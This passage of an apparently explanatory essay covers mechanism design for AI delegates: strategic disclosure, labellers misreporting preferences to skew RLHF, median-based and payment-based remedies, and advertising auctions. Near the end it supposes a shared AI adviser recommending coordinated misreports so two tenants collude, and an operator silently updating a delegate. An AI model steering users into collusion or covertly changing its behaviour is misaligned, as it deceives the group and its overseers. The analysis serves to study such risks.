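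$$\lambda(\alpha)\,\theta + \big(1-\lambda(\alpha)\big)\,\mu$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises with $\alpha$ at a diminishing rate, and the estimate is exact at full disclosure. The cost of disclosure rises at an increasing rate and approaches infinity near full disclosure. The group adopts the average of the two estimates. Each person's loss is the squared distance between that average and her ideal, plus her cost of disclosure.

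In equilibrium, nobody reveals everything, and people whose ideals are close to the starting guess may reveal nothing. The table gives three cases, calculated with $\lambda(\alpha) = \alpha$ and a cost of $-\ln(1-\alpha)$, the functions that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations. All positions are relative to the starting guess.

| The two ideals | Shares revealed | Group's decision | Average of the ideals |
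|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and +3 | 67% and 67% | +2 | +3 |
| +3 and −3 | 89% and 89% | 0 | 0 |
| +3 and +0.5 | 81% and 0% | +1.2 | +1.75 |

In the first case, both people want the same thing and don't get it, because each leaves part of the explaining to the other. People on opposite sides of the guess reveal more, since each has to counteract the other. In the third case, the person with ideal +0.5 reveals nothing and still does better than if both had stated their ideals in person. Her squared distance from the decision is about 0.5 instead of 1.6, because the other person's representative moves only part of the way from the starting guess to that person's ideal.

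Direct participation always leads to at least as good a decision for the pair as using representatives, but it takes effort. Chen and colleagues find that representatives are worthwhile when that effort is great enough. In the first case, it would have to exceed about 2.1 for each member, in the same units as the losses.

These results come from theory and simulation, without human subjects. In the model, members can withhold information but cannot falsify it. If they could, a member who knew that her description counted for two-thirds might describe an ideal of +4.5 so that the representative would estimate +3, undoing the discount as Ana did.

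### Intensity inferred from choices

A delegate can also estimate how much members care from the choices they make. Developers already do this in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a way of training AI systems. People called labellers compare pairs of responses, an algorithm estimates how much each response is worth to them, and the developers train the system to produce highly valued ones. In the usual statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller for whom response A is worth $x$ more than response B picks A with probability

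$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A person can exaggerate her preference for A without stating a number, because the preference appears stronger the more consistently she picks A. If the true difference is 0.5, she should pick A in about 12 of 20 similar comparisons. Picking it in 19 raises the estimate to about 2.9, almost six times the true value.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing RLHF algorithms, including some designed for people with diverse preferences, reward labellers for misreporting their preferences. In an example adapted from the paper, one labeller cares only about accuracy and another only about politeness. The first response scores 0.5 on both, while the second scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on politeness. If both labellers are honest, the first response wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75.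 If the first labeller chooses as though she disliked politeness as much as she likes accuracy, the first response's total falls to 0.5, and the second response, which she prefers, wins with 0.75.

The harm can be much greater than the liar's gain. In another example, one labeller pretends to care intensely about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. The algorithm switches to a response full of that feature. She gains almost nothing, and the others lose nearly everything they could have had. Kleine Buening and colleagues write in their abstract that one strategic labeller can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare". Their proof concerns one particular algorithm, and the loss has an upper limit because the model limits how strong preferences can be. Within that limit, the proof shows that a single labeller can destroy almost all the available welfare.

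With $k$ labellers and no payments, any strategyproof algorithm achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total value in the worst case. For example, an algorithm that always follows one labeller may choose a response worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, even though another response is worth nearly 1 to all $k$. The proof of the bound turns a vote into an RLHF problem and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

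### A remedy based on the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the problem. They assume that each labeller's value for a response is a weighted sum of known features, and that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm then works in three steps:

1. It estimates each labeller's weight on every feature from her choices, with a margin of error.
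2. For each feature, it takes the median of the labellers' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, no labeller could gain by lying. When it has to estimate the weights, her gain from lying is at most roughly proportional to $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons she makes, and $\kappa$ is larger when her comparisons cover the system's possible behaviours poorly. Making four times as many comparisons halves this limit.

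She may still exaggerate a little to prevent an estimation error from reversing the sign of her weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this doesn't harm the group under their assumptions, but it means the delegate can't treat the estimated weights as accurate measures of intensity.

The bound on the group's loss, again ignoring constants and logarithms, is

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

More labellers reduce the first term and increase the second, so a group four times as large needs sixteen times as many comparisons from each person to keep the second term from growing. The first term also depends on the median approaching the mean as the group grows, which is reasonable when preferences are spread symmetrically but fails for a lopsided group. If hundreds of people had ideals in the same proportions as Example B, the median would still be 2 and the mean 3.

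The remedy therefore keeps reports honest mainly by ignoring preference intensity. When the system can adjust each feature separately, only the sign of the median value matters, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. In Example A the median is −10, so the delegate would reject an efficient deal.

### Paying for influence over a shared model

A delegate that uses preference intensities can charge people for the intensities they report. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider several groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that share one language model. Each group reports its size and its scores for possible responses. The provider trains the model to maximise the total score across all members, minus a penalty for departing too far from the original model.

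Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying. For example, it can give its least favourite response an even lower score, which makes the trained model less likely to produce it. Sun and colleagues prevent this with a version of Clarke's rule that counts the training penalty along with the other groups' scores. A group then does best by reporting both its size and its scores honestly, whatever the other groups report. If errors can change each score by up to $\varepsilon$, a group of $w$ people can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its scores.

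To calculate the payments exactly, the provider must retrain the model once for each group, leaving that group out, so ten groups require ten additional training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare versions saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training but no longer guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the additional runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the provider paying some of the groups.

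They illustrated the rule with Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, and two simulated groups. In one task, one group wanted harmless responses and the other wanted humorous ones. Overstating a group's size or distorting its scores improved the result for that group, but raised its payment by more than the benefit. Correctly calculated payments guarantee this, so the more informative finding is that such simple lies would have worked without payments.

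The scheme has two limits for a group like the tenants. Every group's scores must have the same maximum or the same total, so a group can report that it cares more than the others only by claiming more members. The payments also go to the provider, so the surplus problem remains unsolved.

In other proposals, advertisers pay to influence a model's response. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) combines the word-by-word predictions of several models in return for payments, although Sun and colleagues note that it doesn't address misreported preferences. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) proposes a separate auction for each segment of a response, in which ordinary content competes with advertisements. The auctions are meant to raise as much revenue as possible while keeping honest bidding the best strategy.

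*Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) derives a price for an advertiser whose bid gradually changes the wording of a response. Let $x(v)$ be the number of clicks she can expect if she bids $v$ per click, and suppose it never falls as the bid rises. If a bid of zero brings no gain, the only expected payment that makes honesty best is

$$p(v) = v\,x(v) - \int_0^v x(z)\,dz$$

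If clicks rise in proportion to the bid, the payment rises with the square of the bid, as in quadratic voting. But these auctions are meant to earn money for a platform, and a tenants' association would want its money back.

### What an AI delegate could make easier

An AI delegate could explain the rules to each tenant. Detailed payoff tables made laboratory subjects report more honestly under the pivotal rule, and the delegate could prepare such a table for each tenant and let her try out different reports. This might work as well as the printed tables did, but that is a conjecture, and she would also have to trust the explanation.

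The delegate could also calculate the payments, which is easy in Examples A and B but takes a lot of computation if each payment requires another training run. Dube's experiments suggest that ordinary software should do the arithmetic. When Dube told five models the formula for the cap, two adjusted their bids almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected and left their clients with more to gain from misreporting than before. However, four of the five chose the best bid when they only had to pick from a short list.

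A system that negotiates every week might also link hundreds of small decisions through quotas on members' reports. Setting these quotas requires estimating how often members feel strongly, and whether the system could do that well enough is speculation.

The experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* provides some evidence for inferring preference intensity from behavior, but it concerns only accidental errors. The work on RLHF shows that people with a stake in the outcome can also misrepresent their preferences through their choices.

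Conduct that requires a sacrifice is harder to fake. A tenant who has paid a plumber herself gives better evidence that she cares about repairs than one who has complained ten times. But if tenants know that the delegate looks at their bills, some may pay for repairs they don't need because the influence is worth more to them than the money. They would then be buying influence at whatever price the plumber charges, and there is no reason to expect that price to lead to an efficient decision.

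### Trusting the operator, and members' own advisers

All of these schemes assume that the delegate follows the rule it has published. Dube writes that every deployment of a proxy assumes that the proxy is loyal without certifying it. Calculating a member's largest possible gain from lying is intractable in general, but an auditor can estimate it by trying many reports on behalf of many sample members. This estimate applies only to the version tested. If a provider silently updates the model, honesty may stop being members' best choice, and they would have no way of knowing.

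Dube advises people to tell a proxy only what it needs to find their best action. If members of a group do this, the delegate may miss the efficient decision, because finding it requires knowing how strongly each member feels. An operator can also influence the result without breaking any rule. In Chen and colleagues' model, it could do so through the starting guess, which makes up a third of each estimate when two people with the same ideal reveal two-thirds of their information.

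Members may also have their own AI advisers. Seventeen of Dube's models found the best bid when told only to maximise the client's gain, so an adviser could probably find profitable lies that people miss. Under Clarke's rule, a good adviser would tell a member who acts alone to be honest. Many laboratory subjects failed to work out that honesty was their best strategy. Under quadratic voting, tenants who all used the same adviser might share one estimate of how much a vote matters, as the theory requires.

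The same adviser could also help Ben and Chloe collude. They currently have to find each other, compare their losses and agree on what to report. An adviser that served both would already know their losses and could recommend that each report −100, without either having to propose the plan. Dube mentions collusion among proxies as a problem that delegation inherits, but does not test it.
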